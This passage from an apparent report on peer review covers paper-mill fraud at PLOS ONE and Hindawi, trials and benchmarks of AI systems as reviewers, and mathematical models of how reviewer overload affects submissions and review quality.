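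Richardson and colleagues also examined whether fraudulent papers tend to pass through the same editors. They studied *PLOS ONE*, a large open-access journal that names the editor who handled each paper. It had published 276,956 articles since 2006 and retracted 702 of them. For each of its 18,329 editors, the researchers calculated how many retractions would be likely by chance, allowing for changes in the retraction rate over time. They did the same for papers that had comments on PubPeer, and also looked for authors whose papers went unusually often to the suspicious editors.

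These tests identified 45 people, or 0.25% of all editors. They had handled 1.3% of the journal's articles but 30.2% of its retracted ones. By these figures, the journal later retracted about 5.9% of the papers they handled, compared with 0.18% for everyone else. Twenty-five of the 45 had also written papers that *PLOS ONE* retracted. One group, active between 2020 and 2023, sent most of their own submissions to one another, and the journal has since retracted more than half of the papers they accepted.

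Part of this concentration may come from how journals investigate. A journal that suspects an editor has good reason to examine everything that editor accepted, and may give less attention to papers other editors handled. This could exaggerate the difference in retraction rates, though it would not explain why the group sent their papers to one another. The analysis also does not prove that every editor it identified was dishonest.

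Richardson and colleagues then compared the growth of suspected paper-mill output with the growth of retractions. They combined several lists compiled by experts, which together contained 32,786 suspected papers. The last two columns of the table are calculated from their doubling times.

| | Doubling time | Growth per year | Growth over six years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Suspected paper-mill papers | 1.5 years | 59% | 16-fold |
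| Retracted papers | 3.3 years | 23% | 3.5-fold |
| Papers with PubPeer comments | 3.6 years | 21% | 3.2-fold |
| All papers | 15 years | 5% | 1.3-fold |

At these rates, the number of suspected papers per retraction doubles every two and three-quarter years. Research output may have grown faster than the table indicates. The publishers' association STM (2026) reports that it rose from 3.9 million papers to 5.7 million in five years, but that is about 8% a year, far below the 59% growth in suspected papers.

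The growth in suspected papers is less certain than the growth in retractions. Richardson and colleagues acknowledge that fraud may always have been widespread, and that the apparent growth could come from changes in detection. But experts generally believe that most paper-mill papers remain undetected, so the total could be much larger than the number listed.

Removing a journal from an index does not necessarily stop businesses that guarantee publication in it. Richardson and colleagues followed one such company, whose list of journals grew from 14 in January 2018 to 86 in March 2024. When the Scopus index dropped a group of these journals, the company removed them from its website and added others.

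### Reviewer shortage or weak controls

A shortage of reviewers could have contributed to the fraud at Hindawi. Guest editors find authors and reviewers through their own contacts, which helps a publisher that has trouble finding them itself. Richardson and colleagues mention a similar weakness at *PLOS ONE*. The journal is supposed to assign editors at random, but it has difficulty recruiting them for most submissions and lets authors recommend one, so an author may get the editor they want. A journal with plenty of willing editors could more easily ignore these recommendations.

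However, weak controls explain the Hindawi case better than a shortage of reviewers does. A publisher that cannot find enough reviewers can publish fewer special issues, yet *Wireless Communications and Mobile Computing* increased its output about twelvefold. Verifying a guest editor's identity takes little specialist knowledge, so a lack of experts does not explain why the checks were so limited. Recruiting additional honest reviewers would not have helped as long as corrupt guest editors could choose others.

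The reviews did not show the usual signs of a shortage either. Overworked reviewers tend to decline or reply late, but some of these reports arrived suspiciously fast. A publisher that judged reviewers by speed alone might have rated the fraudulent ones among its best. *PLOS ONE* once encouraged editors to aim for quick decisions, though it has since made this less of a priority.

When a reader asked Flynn whether paying publishers by volume had contributed to the problem, he replied that he would be "hard-pressed to quantify this". He agreed that open-access publishers face economic pressure to publish more, but said that the same kinds of fraud occur in journals at every level.

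Wiley's critics are much harsher. James Heathers, who investigates research misconduct, argues in *The Hindawi Files. Part 2* that the dangers of special issues were public knowledge well before Wiley acted and had already affected other publishers. *For Better Science* alleges that Hindawi's research integrity staff lost their jobs after the sale. If true, this would be direct evidence that controls weakened under Wiley, but there is no independent confirmation.

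Differences between publishers also suggest that a general shortage of reviewers was not the main cause. Hindawi's retraction rate is about 80 times Elsevier's and 50 times that of Wiley's other journals, although all need reviewers from the same research community. But these ratios partly reflect how thoroughly each publisher investigated. Oppenlaender points out that ACM describes its threshold for retraction as "extremely high", so a low rate may not mean that a publisher has few flawed papers.

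*The Landscape of problematic papers in the field of non-coding RNA* (2025) provides some evidence that paper mills seek out journals with weak controls. Problematic papers in this field were concentrated in a limited number of journals, some of which seemed to put quantity before quality control. When a damaged reputation made a journal less useful to paper mills, the number of papers it published fell sharply.

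It would be better to compare special issues with regular issues of the same journal, since both need reviewers from the same fields. Most of the papers in Hindawi's mass retractions came from special issues. But Oppenlaender's totals do not separate the two kinds of paper, and calculating a retraction rate for each would also require the number of papers published. Special issues do not always lead to collapse. Petrou (2023), a publishing analyst, attributes both the rise of MDPI, another open-access publisher, and the fall of Hindawi to guest editors.

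The *PLOS ONE* results show that similar fraud can occur without an impostor running a special issue. Both publishers were vulnerable because one editor could accept or reject many papers with little effective supervision. Special issues made this worse at Hindawi because the same person could also recruit the authors. On this evidence, weak controls and the pursuit of volume were probably the main causes, while difficulty finding reviewers may have made delegating more tempting. Hindawi's invitation records from before 2021 would help show how hard it was to find reviewers.

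Fraud can also make a shortage worse. Richardson and colleagues report that some publishers suspect up to one in seven submissions of coming from paper mills. If honest reviewers were sent those papers as often as genuine ones, they would have a sixth more papers to review. Singer (2025) argues in *Confronting the inevitable* that AI is pushing the cost of producing a fraudulent paper towards zero while peer review remains expensive. At Hindawi, complicit reviewers handled much of the fraudulent work, but more of these papers may reach honest reviewers as publishers improve their checks on guest editors.

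## Trials of AI systems as reviewers

AI makes papers, fraudulent or honest, easy to produce, but it may also make them easy to check. If AI systems review well enough, a shortage of willing experts need not limit how much a field can check. This is the strongest reply to the claim that checking cannot keep up. Two conferences have tested parts of it openly, unlike reviewers who use LLMs covertly.

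An AI system could screen papers before experts see them, help a human reviewer, or replace one. A screening system must rarely stop a good paper. A system that only helps can make some mistakes, provided the reviewer notices them. A replacement has to find most of what the reviewer would have found, and somebody still has to decide whether to believe its review.

### An AI review for every paper at AAAI-26

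*AI-Assisted Peer Review at Scale* (Biswas, Schoepp and colleagues, 2026) describes how AAAI-26 gave each of the 22,977 papers in full review one clearly labelled AI review. OpenAI's GPT-5 examined each paper's argument, presentation, evaluations, correctness and significance in separate stages. It could run code to check calculations and search the web for related work. It then drafted a review, criticised the draft and revised it. A second model flagged reviews with possible problems, such as revealing an author's identity, and the organisers inspected those themselves.

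The system produced all the reviews in less than 24 hours for under $1 per paper, using credits donated by OpenAI. If a review takes three hours, as Leike assumed, people would have needed about 69,000 hours to write as many. But the AI reviews contained no scores or recommendations and did not replace any human reviewers. Each paper still had at least two human reviews in the first phase, so the pilot gave everyone more to read.

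Authors, reviewers and chairs returned 5,834 questionnaires, each about one review, and 2,009 were about AI reviews. Respondents rated their agreement with statements about the review from −2 to 2. On average, they rated AI reviews better than human reviews on six of nine criteria. The table shows the five largest advantages for AI reviews and the three criteria on which human reviews did better.

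| Criterion | Better on average | Difference |
|---|---|---|
| Identifying technical errors | AI | 0.67 |
| Raising points the respondent had not considered | AI | 0.61 |
| Suggesting improvements to presentation | AI | 0.54 |
| Suggesting improvements to research design | AI | 0.49 |
| Thoroughness | AI | 0.48 |
| Not overemphasising minor issues | Human | 0.38 |
| Not making technical errors | Human | 0.22 |
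| Not making wrong or unhelpful suggestions | Human | 0.11 |

These differences probably make the AI reviews look better than they were. Authors preferred the AI reviews more strongly than other respondents did, but authors tend to rate a review lower when it recommends rejection, and the AI reviews did not recommend acceptance or rejection. Authors also supplied 65% of the responses about human reviews but only 29% of those about AI reviews. If authors judge reviews more harshly than reviewers and chairs do, that alone would lower the average for human reviews. Participation was voluntary, and the responses cover at most 9% of the AI reviews.

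Reviewers and chairs saw AI and human reviews as complementary. About 47% agreed that the AI review had found concerns a human would have struggled to catch, and 49% agreed that it had missed points a human would probably have caught. Only 14% said the AI review changed their evaluation of the paper. In written comments, the most common complaint was that AI reviews judged novelty and significance poorly.

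Biswas and colleagues also tested the system on 783 altered versions of papers from the previous year's conference, each with one error planted by GPT-5.4. The system found 63.9% of the errors, while GPT-5 with a single prompt found 42.9%. The system did best on errors of correctness (76%) and worst on errors about a paper's significance (45%). These rates can't be fairly compared with the roughly 30% of major errors that *BMJ* reviewers found, because the papers and errors were too different.

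Many of the planted errors were trivial. Two people inspected a sample of 35 and agreed that only 22 were errors a review should mention. The weakest examples concerned presentation and significance, where the system found the fewest errors, so it may be better at finding errors that matter than the overall figure suggests. However, the test didn't count false alarms.

### Feedback on reviewers' reports at ICLR 2025

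ICLR used AI to help reviewers improve their reviews rather than to write additional ones. *Can LLM feedback enhance review quality?* (Thakkar, Yuksekgonul and colleagues, 2025) reports a randomised trial with 44,831 reviews. In the feedback group, a system built on Claude Sonnet 3.5 checked reviews for vague criticisms, questions that the paper already answered and unprofessional remarks. Reviewers received private suggestions about an hour after submitting a review and could ignore them. The system did not propose new criticisms of the paper. It cost around 50 cents per review.

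Of the reviewers who received suggestions, 26.6% updated their reports, compared with 9.4% in the control group. This comparison slightly exaggerates the effect by leaving out 3,521 reviews in the feedback group that got no suggestions, mostly because they needed none. With those reviews included, at least 22.4% of the feedback group updated their reports, a difference of at least 13 percentage points instead of 17.

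The updated reviews grew by an average of 80 words. In *Leveraging LLM feedback to enhance review quality*, Zou and Thakkar report that machine learning researchers preferred the updated version in 89% of blind comparisons. Length may explain some of that preference, since NeurIPS participants gave higher ratings to reviews that researchers had merely padded. Authors' replies to reviewers in the feedback group were also 48 words longer on average.

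Zou and Thakkar found no significant difference in the share of papers accepted. The trial therefore supports using AI to make criticisms clearer, but it doesn't show that reviewers noticed more errors. Reviewers also had to read the suggestions and revise their reports, which added to their work. Claude Sonnet 3.5 was released in June 2024, so a current model might give better suggestions.

### Expert ratings of individual criticisms

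*On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* is the most careful comparison of what AI and human reviewers write. GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3.0 Pro reviewed the original manuscripts of 82 papers that Nature-family journals later published, with access to the supplementary files and any submitted code. Forty-five scientists who knew the papers' subjects judged whether each criticism was correct, whether it was significant and whether the reviewer gave enough evidence for it. The table gives averages across papers.

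| Reviewer | Correct | Correct, significant and well supported |
|---|---|---|
| Best-rated human | 92.3% | 48.2% |
| Lowest-rated human | 79.1% | 36.2% |
| GPT-5.2 | 86.2% | 60.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 83.7% | 53.1% |
| Gemini 3.0 Pro | 81.9% | 50.2% |

The AI reviewers were wrong more often than the best human reviewer, but their correct criticisms were more often significant. The format may have helped the AI reviewers, which could each make at most five criticisms and had instructions to put the most important first. Human reviewers could add any number of small corrections, which lowered their percentages. In total, the best-rated humans received about twice as many fully favourable ratings as GPT-5.2. The scientists knew which reviewers were AI systems, and two scientists who rated the same criticism agreed on its significance only 60% of the time.

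The scientists complained most often that AI reviewers did not know what was normal in a field. GPT-5.2 faulted a particle physics paper for not publishing details of its analysis that researchers at CERN routinely keep internal. AI reviewers also often said something was missing when it was in the paper. Claude Opus 4.5 criticised a study of air quality for failing to correct a known bias, although the paper included an equation to do so.

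The AI reviewers were better at laborious checks, such as testing statistical assumptions and comparing a paper with its code. One scientist was impressed that GPT-5.2 had read the code, and admitted that he or she didn't regularly do so because it takes too long. This is an advantage in a shortage, because busy reviewers tend to skip such checks.

The researchers then built an automated benchmark from the ratings and used it to test newer models, which did not clearly do better. Claude Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.7 both raised just under 40% of the human criticisms that experts had approved. The share fell from 32% with GPT-5.2 to 27% with GPT-5.4, and from 38% with Gemini 3.0 Pro to 14% with Gemini 3.1 Pro. Valid criticisms that no human made don't count towards the score, so a low score doesn't necessarily mean a poor review.

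### Overlap between AI reviewers

If one AI review costs less than a dollar, a conference could commission several for each paper. The extra reviews would add more if they raised different criticisms. To measure the overlap, *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* paired every criticism in one review with every criticism in another review of the same paper. GPT-5.4 judged whether the criticisms in each pair made the same point about the same part of the paper, and the researchers corrected for its error rate.

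Two different AI reviewers made the same criticism in 20.9% of pairs, while two human reviewers did so in 3.4%. The paper's introduction gives 21.0% and 3.1%, but the 3.1% seems to leave out pairs that also cited the same evidence.

The sixfold gap arises partly because the AI reviews make fewer criticisms. Suppose two human reviewers make nine criticisms each and share three of them. Three of the 81 possible pairs then match, or 3.7%. If two AI reviewers make four criticisms each and also share three, three of only 16 pairs match, or 19%. These counts are close to the averages in the study.

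The share of criticisms that only one reviewer on a panel of three made is less sensitive to length. It was 45% for humans and 24% for AI reviewers. The AI reviewers therefore did overlap much more, even though there were fewer other criticisms that each of theirs could match.

An extra reviewer improves detection only by catching what the others missed, so a second or third AI reviewer probably adds less than another human would.

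The researchers estimated what this means for authors by combining the existing reviews of 53 papers into panels. In the table, useful criticisms are those that were correct, significant and well supported.

| Panel | Criticisms per paper | Useful criticisms | Useful criticisms that only one reviewer made |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 humans | 25.8 | 11.2 | 3.9 |
| 2 humans, 1 AI | 21.4 | 9.9 | 3.9 |
| 1 human, 2 AI | 17.1 | 8.7 | 3.5 |
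| 3 AI | 12.7 | 7.5 | 1.8 |

Replacing one human with an AI reviewer worsened the results only slightly, but replacing all three more than halved the number of useful criticisms that only one reviewer made. This last column leaves out serious flaws that two or more reviewers noticed, so it understates what an AI panel finds. The limit of five criticisms also reduced what the AI panels found. On the automated benchmark, GPT-5.4 raised 42% of the approved human criticisms when it could make up to 15, and 27% when limited to five.

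Three AI reviewers together covered 83% of the parts of a paper that human reviewers criticised, but made only 46% of the human reviewers' criticisms, so the human reviewers would still have added about half of their points to the AI reviews.

### Missed errors, repeated runs and manipulation

Different models complement each other better without a limit on length. For *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, Litvak (2026) planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers and gave the papers to several models and two commercial reviewing tools. GPT-5.5 found the most errors, 71. Claude Sonnet 4.6 found 60, Claude Opus 4.8 found 52, Gemini 3.1 Pro found 42, and the commercial tool Reviewer3 found 30. All the systems together found 93.

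The seven errors that every system missed were omissions, so AI systems seem worse at noticing missing information than at noticing mistakes. In one paper, for example, Litvak had deleted the authors' statement that they had reported all their measures and exclusions. Without it, a careful reviewer would ask whether the authors had tried several analyses and reported only the ones that worked.

High detection came with many comments. Per paper, GPT-5.5 made about 51, and the systems in Litvak's main comparison together made more than 360, many of which must have been repeats. Litvak did not check how many comments were correct or verify all 100 planted errors by hand. But the detection rate is in line with a benchmark Litvak cites, in which the best system found 71.6% of the errors across eight other subject areas.

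Litvak also ran each general-purpose model on the same papers three times, but the repeat runs uncovered no additional errors. A model's mistakes therefore seem systematic, and asking the same model again is a poor substitute for a second reviewer. Different settings might produce more varied results.

AI has done much worse when leading an investigation. Brodeur and colleagues compared 103 teams that tried to reproduce published results. Teams working without AI succeeded 94% of the time, teams with AI assistance 91%, and teams that let AI lead only about 37%. Reproducing a result is harder than commenting on a paper and has a clearer test of success.

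Authors can also learn to satisfy an AI reviewer. *The Emerging AI Paper-Review Arms Race* describes controlled studies in which researchers shifted AI reviewers' judgments without improving a paper's evidence, for instance by repeatedly revising the text in response to an AI system's feedback. Clearer writing may explain some of the shift, and the studies don't show that conferences would have changed their decisions. But tests on papers whose authors had no reason to adapt probably overstate how reliable AI reviewers would be in regular use. The AAAI organisers have kept their exact prompts secret to make manipulation harder.

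The newest models in these trials are GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, which Litvak tested in June 2026. Developers have released more capable models since. The results for Claude and Gemini suggest that a newer model is not automatically a better reviewer, so conferences would need to test each one.

### How much expert time remains

No AI system in these studies could reject a paper, so the evidence for automatic screening is weak. Every manuscript in the Nature-family study eventually led to a publication, yet the AI reviewers made about four criticisms of each, and most were correct and significant. A screening system therefore has to judge whether a flaw is fatal, and experts found AI reviewers poor at judging how serious a problem was. AI reviewers would also make at least one incorrect criticism of 45% of papers if each of four criticisms independently had an 86% chance of being correct.

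An editor could still use an AI review to decide where to look for errors. Refine.ink, the other commercial tool that Litvak tested, found 57 of the 100 planted errors, including some that no other system caught, at about $50 per paper. The American Economic Association and the Econometric Society have announced that they will add its assessments to their journals' submission process.

Checking an AI review takes expert time. The scientists in the Nature-family study spent about seven minutes on each rating. At that rate, checking an AI review with four criticisms would take about half an hour, and checking GPT-5.5's 51 comments on one of Litvak's papers would take about six hours, twice as long as Leike allowed for a whole review. Most readers would skim, but then they might act on incorrect comments or overlook correct ones.

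Having another AI system do this check saves time but loses some useful criticism. The researchers had GPT-5.4 review the criticisms made by panels of three humans and remove those it rated as weak. The number of criticisms that fell short of the experts' standard dropped from 14.6 to 5.3 per paper, but the number of useful criticisms that only one reviewer had made also fell, from 3.9 to 1.9.

The evidence is strongest for AI as an assistant. In the ICLR trial it made reports more specific, and in the AAAI pilot it offered points that reviewers might have missed. Neither trial reduced the number of human reviews or measured any saving in reviewers' time. At a conference short of reviewers, such help could improve each review without making up for the missing ones.

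The panel comparison suggests that if an AI replaced one of three human reviewers, authors would receive about as much useful criticism. But the comparison only counted criticisms and did not test whether editors would make equally good decisions. Suppose a human review takes three hours and an expert spends half an hour checking the AI review. Expert time per paper would fall from 9 hours to 6.5, so the same experts could handle 38% more papers. ScholarOne recorded submissions growing by 33% a year in early 2026. At that rate, the growth would use up the added capacity in just over a year.

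## Mathematical models of overloaded review

The quality of reviewing affects whether authors choose to submit. The estimate that an AI reviewer would offset about a year of a conference's growth leaves out this effect. Four models from 2026 describe how authors, reviewers and institutions might respond to overload. Most of their numbers are illustrative, so the models show what follows from certain assumptions but can't forecast what will happen.

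### The feedback between submissions and noisy reviews

The biologist Carl Bergstrom and the statistician Kevin Gross argue that overload can feed on itself. More submissions make reviews less accurate, inaccurate reviews give weak papers a better chance, and authors therefore submit more of them. Bergstrom and Gross (2026), in *Screening, sorting, and the feedback cycles that imperil peer review*, adapt a model of grant competitions by the economists Jérôme Adda and Marco Ottaviani. In its simplest form, each author has one paper and can send it to an elite journal or publish it elsewhere. The model has six variables:

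- *k*, the share of all papers that the elite journal has room for
- *c*, the author's cost of submitting, including the delay if the journal rejects the paper
- *v*, the author's gain from acceptance
- σ<sub>X</sub>, the error in authors' opinions of their own papers
- σ<sub>Y</sub>, the error in reviewers' scores, or review noise
- *L*, the share of authors who submit

Authors submit if their chance of acceptance multiplied by *v* exceeds *c*, so the lowest chance among those who submit is *c*/*v*. The journal sets its threshold to fill its space. An earlier version of the paper, *Will anyone review this paper?* (2025), proves that these two conditions have exactly one solution at each level of noise, and that more noise always increases submissions.

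In one of Bergstrom and Gross's examples, the journal has room for a fifth of all papers and acceptance is worth five times the cost of submitting. Authors' errors are as large as the typical difference in quality between papers. Reviewers' errors are equally large at first and then double, which lowers the correlation between scores and quality from 0.71 to 0.45. The table shows the model's solution for these values, with submission costing 10 points and acceptance worth 50.

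| Author's ranking of own paper | Chance with accurate review | Expected net gain | Chance with noisy review | Expected net gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30th percentile | 14% | −3.0 | 19% | −0.6 |
| 40th percentile | 18% | −1.1 | 21% | +0.7 |
| 90th percentile | 49% | +14.3 | 39% | +9.5 |

The author at the 40th percentile submits when reviews are noisy but not when they are accurate. Among 1,000 authors, noisy reviews raise the number who submit from about 545 to 655, although the journal still publishes 200 papers.

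This becomes a feedback loop if the extra submissions make reviews even noisier. Bergstrom and Gross think they would, because editors invite their most accurate reviewers first. With more papers to handle, editors must either ask those reviewers to do more or invite less accurate ones.

Whether the loop settles depends on the strength of both effects. Suppose that a 1% rise in noise increases submissions by *A*%, and a 1% rise in submissions increases noise by *B*%. Something outside the loop, such as bigger career rewards for publishing, then raises submissions by 1%. The total rise, after all the rounds of feedback, is

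1% ÷ (1 − *A* × *B*)

as long as *A* × *B* is below one. If it is above one, each round is larger than the last and submissions run away. Bergstrom and Gross discuss shocks that take longer to fade and don't give a condition for a runaway, but this one follows from their model. In the example above, *A* is about 0.26. If noise grows in proportion to submissions (*B* = 1), the initial 1% becomes 1.4%. At *B* = 3 it becomes about 5%, and the runaway begins at about *B* = 3.8.

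Even a runaway has a limit, because authors stop submitting once their costs outweigh the rewards. The share who submit cannot exceed *k* × *v*/*c*, which is 100% in this example. At that limit, reviews are almost random and authors as a group gain nothing from the journal.

With Bergstrom and Gross's numbers, the feedback loop is far from running away. In another example, they set review noise at 0.25 + √*L*, which makes *B* about 0.4. The loop then adds only about a tenth to the initial rise in submissions.

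Having several elite journals increases reviewers' workload because authors can resubmit rejected papers elsewhere. Noisy reviews make this worse, since authors learn less from a rejection and have more reason to try again. In an extreme case, authors know exactly how good their papers are and can try any number of journals. Only the best papers enter review, and all of them get published eventually. Review then only deters other submissions, and each rejection of a good paper adds to reviewers' work.

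The model's main assumption is that reviewers' accuracy falls as their load rises. The two NeurIPS consistency experiments provide little evidence about *B*, because reviewers had similar loads in both years. Nobody has measured *A* either. The model also holds paper quality fixed, but authors may put less work into a paper if they expect careless reviews.

### Scores that rest on proxies

The proxy model deals with how authors divide their effort. In You, Cao and Gurevych (2026), in *Preventing the Collapse of Peer Review Requires Verification-First AI*, reviewers check some papers thoroughly and judge the rest by a proxy, meaning something easier to assess than the truth, such as a benchmark score or dense mathematics. A paper has a true value *T* and receives a score *S*. Judging by proxy adds an error Δ, which averages zero and has no connection with *T*. The share of papers that reviewers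 check thoroughly is *q*, and it depends on what You and colleagues call verification pressure:

pressure = claims × hours per decisive check ÷ reviewer hours available

If pressure is one or less, reviewers can check everything. Above one, *q* is one divided by the pressure. Suppose that 10,000 papers make one claim each, each check takes six hours, and the evidence from a check is only half decisive. In the model, this amounts to 12 hours per decisive check. With 60,000 reviewer hours available, pressure is 2 and reviewers check half of the papers.

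The last term, *r*, is the variance of the proxy error divided by the variance of true value among the submissions. It rises when authors get better at exploiting the proxy. It also rises in a mature field where real improvements have become small, because the same error then hides more of the difference between papers. The law linking scores to truth is

correlation of *S* and *T* = 1 ÷ √(1 + (1 − *q*)² × *r*)

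This formula doesn't quite match the process that You and colleagues describe. They say that reviewers either check a paper or judge it by proxy, but their equation gives every paper a score with a reduced proxy error. If reviewers check a random share *q* and rely entirely on the proxy for the rest, (1 − *q*) should not be squared. The table compares the two versions for *r* = 5, a value You and colleagues use as an illustration.

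| Pressure | Papers checked | Correlation, published law | Correlation, random checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 100% | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 1.1 | 90% | 0.98 | 0.82 |
| 2.0 | 50% | 0.67 | 0.53 |
| 10.0 | 10% | 0.44 | 0.43 |

In both versions, scores become less informative as pressure rises. Mild overload appears almost harmless under the published law, but under the corrected one, scores are substantially less informative even when reviewers leave only a tenth of papers unchecked.

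Authors in the model divide one unit of effort between real research, *e*, and improving how the paper looks under the proxy. Their payoff is

*f*(*e*) + (1 − *q*) × γ × (1 − *e*)

Here *f* is the return on real research, which rises with effort at a diminishing rate, and γ is the return on improving the proxy when nobody checks. Authors shift effort to the proxy until the two marginal returns are equal. They do no real research if (1 − *q*) × γ is at least the return on the first bit of real research.

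Suppose that return starts at 4 and falls steadily to zero as *e* rises to 1, and that γ is 5. If reviewers check half of the papers, the return on the proxy is 2.5 and authors spend 37.5% of their effort on real research. If reviewers check 20% or less, authors do no real research. If AI writing tools double γ to 10, authors do none whenever reviewers check 60% or less.

The condition for collapse does not include *r* or the current correlation between scores and truth. You et al. conclude that a good record does not protect a prestigious venue, because authors' incentives can change while its scores still look reliable. They call collapse a "mathematical inevitability" if checking capacity stays fixed while claims and the return on the proxy grow exponentially.

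That conclusion depends heavily on the payoffs. If γ stays below the return on the first bit of real work, authors do some research even if nobody ever checks. If a paper with no real research would be worthless, so that the first bit of effort has an extremely high return, effort can shrink but never reaches zero. The model therefore gives good reason to expect less effort on truth when checks are rare, but much weaker reason to expect none.

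You and colleagues present no measurements. They suggest rerunning the experiments in a sample of papers and comparing the reported gains with those that survive. The variance of the surviving gains would approximate the variance of true value, and the differences between reported and surviving gains would approximate the proxy error. They accept that the theory would be wrong or incomplete if scores in some field stayed close to the truth despite high pressure and a high *r*. Existing studies show that authors' use of LLMs has weakened polished prose as a signal, but not that authors do less real research as a result.

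### Whether authors would volunteer for rejection

Both models so far treat authors as self-interested. In *Can We Volunteer Out of the Peer Review Crisis?*, Tang, Handfield and Garcia (2026) ask whether authors who also care about the quality of published research would reduce the load voluntarily. Their thought experiment, which they do not recommend as a policy, is a lottery in which authors can let the journal reject their paper at random before review, with a fixed probability such as 10%.

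The venue accepts a fixed number of papers, so the lottery affects only how well it chooses them. If a share *w* of submissions survives to review, noise falls to

original noise × *w*<sup>β</sup>

where β is the noise elasticity, the percentage by which noise falls when the load falls by 1%. It plays the same role as *B* in the feedback loop. If everyone enters a 10% lottery and β is 8, the value Tang and colleagues use for most of their results, noise falls by 57%. If β is 1, it falls by only 10%, which may not make up for the good papers lost.

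Authors know the quality of their own papers. Each gains from publication, dislikes rejection, and cares somewhat about the average quality of what the venue publishes. In equilibrium, only authors whose papers fall below some quality threshold enter the lottery. Their papers have little chance of acceptance, so they lose little by entering. However, too few authors enter, because each gets only a small part of the benefit.

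The result depends on how much weight authors give to private gain relative to the quality of the literature. Voluntary entry achieves almost none of the best possible improvement when private gain makes up 90% of the combined weight, but more than 80% of it when private gain makes up 10%. Voluntary entry also achieves less in a larger community, because each author's choice has less effect. The improvement roughly halves when the number of authors rises from 100 to 500. Cutting the weight on private gain from 50% to 30% would restore it, but large conferences have many thousands of authors.

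The most important assumption is that β is high. Tang and colleagues acknowledge that their value of 8 is illustrative and that ICLR data suggest a lower one. A value of 8 is also hard to reconcile with recent growth at ICLR, where submissions per reviewer rose from 0.63 to 0.90 between 2025 and 2026. If the same formula applied to a rising load, reviews would have become about 17 times as noisy in one year, leaving scores almost unrelated to quality. Nobody has reported anything close to that, and Huang found no clear rise in arbitrariness at ICLR in earlier years.

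Tang and colleagues leave out the loop that Bergstrom and Gross describe, and suggest that their estimates of the lottery's benefit may therefore be conservative. That may be true for a modest β. But a β of 8 is more than twice the level at which submissions would grow without limit in the worked example of the loop, so the two models cannot simply be combined at that value.

### When review becomes nominal

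Naito takes as a premise an earlier paper's claim that review becomes nominal if the volume of material stays above reviewers' capacity. The institution still records each item as reviewed and approved, but reviewers no longer have time to examine it properly. The claim requires accountability, open submission, and reviewing capacity that grows slowly.

Overload makes review nominal only if the institution also keeps processing everything and reviewers absorb the extra work by spending less time on each item. If a journal insists on four hours per review, the queue grows or editors desk-reject more papers, but the remaining reviews can be as thorough as before. ScholarOne's editors have responded partly by desk-rejecting more papers.

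Even then, the change is gradual. If reviewers start with four hours per paper and total reviewing time stays fixed while submissions grow by 30% a year, they have about three hours per paper after one year, one hour after five and 17 minutes after ten. The model doesn't show at what point a review stops being useful, because that depends on how many errors people catch in a given time. The patent studies that Naito cites support the general direction, but no experiment has measured the effect of workload on academic reviewers.

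### Which measures work in which model

The table shows what four measures would do in each model. If a model does not include a measure, the table gives the effect derived from the model's equations where possible.

| Measure | Feedback loop | Proxy model | Volunteering model | Nominal review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Higher submission costs | Deter authors of weak papers | Leave fewer claims to check | Not included | Delay overload, or slow growth if the cost rises with each extra paper |
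| Limits on the reviewed load | Stop load from adding noise | Raise the share checked | Help if β is high | Protect the time per review |
| Better triage | Helps, but less if journals share reviewers | Frees time for thorough checks | Not included | Delays overload |
| Random thorough audits | Deter weak papers if failure is costly | Reduce the return on the proxy | Not included | Take up reviewing time |

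In the feedback-loop example, doubling the cost of submitting would cut the share of authors who submit from 55% to 36%. If the noise in reviews also doubled, only 41% would submit, so a higher cost can more than offset the effect of noisier reviews. But the total cost to authors would rise, because each submission would cost twice as much and the number of submissions would fall by only about a third. If the cost were a fee, it would also favour authors at wealthy institutions. Bergstrom and Gross expect competition between journals to keep costs low, because strong authors would move to a journal where submitting costs less.

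Naito rejects fees for similar reasons and proposes a waiting period instead. The institution would measure the burden of each submission by counting features such as pages and references. Each submission above a set burden or beyond a personal allowance would require a verified person to wait before it could enter review. In simulations with assumed values, this system delays overload by a median of three years compared with improving supervision alone. In most of the simulations, that advantage disappears if authors learn to get around the system within about six years.

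Naito's system also caps reviewers' total hours. Suppose that reviewers have 100 hours a week and receive papers that need 130. They can examine each paper properly, but the backlog grows by 30 hours a week and reaches almost 16 weeks of work after a year. To stop it growing, the institution must admit fewer papers. If it could review everything today and submissions grew by 30% a year, it could admit only 27% of them after five years with the same reviewer hours. The cap makes the shortage visible, because reviewers no longer absorb it by rushing, and somebody must decide whose work goes unreviewed.

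A limit on submissions per author, like ICLR's, is weaker than a cap on total submissions, because the number of authors can keep growing. A per-author limit would have no effect in the simplest version of the feedback loop, where each author has only one paper. Limiting how often authors can resubmit the same paper would have more effect there, since resubmissions cause much of the load when there are several journals.

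Triage, or desk rejection, means rejecting weak papers before full review. In Bergstrom and Gross's examples, accurate desk rejection benefits the authors, readers and reviewers of a single journal. But journals that share reviewers use it too little, because the journal that requests a review gets its full benefit, while tiring the reviewer harms all of them. *Will anyone review this paper?* gives a formal version of this argument. Suppose the value of a review to the journal, compared with desk-rejecting the paper, falls evenly from +1 for the best reviewer to −1 for the worst. A single journal would send half of its papers to reviewers. Three journals sharing the same reviewers would send out three-quarters, and a very large number of journals would send out nearly everything, at which point the average review would be no better for them than a desk rejection.

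Triage can work despite large errors in individual judgments if many people judge each paper. *Change the Funnel, Not Who May Submit* (2026) models a system in which twenty researchers first judge a short summary of each paper. The system accepts 90.5% of papers ranked between the top 3% and the top 10% in quality if each of these judgments is twice as noisy as a full review, and 85.8% if each is three times as noisy. At ten summaries an hour, this step would take two hours of researchers' time per paper, compared with about twelve for four full reviews. But nobody has measured how noisy such quick judgments are, so these results depend on the assumption that they are two to three times as noisy as full reviews.

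You et al. recommend random audits of accepted papers, such as rerunning the code, but do not include a penalty in their equations. A penalty is easy to add to the earlier example with γ = 5, where reviewers who check only 10% of papers leave a return of 4.5 on the proxy and authors do no real research. Suppose the venue also audits 5% of papers, and an author who put all their effort into the proxy would lose 20 points if audited, with a proportionally smaller loss for less effort on the proxy. The expected loss lowers the return on the proxy to 3.5, and authors put 12.5% of their effort into real research. Doubling the audit rate to 10% would raise this to 37.5%, the same as if reviewers checked half of all papers before acceptance and there were no audits.

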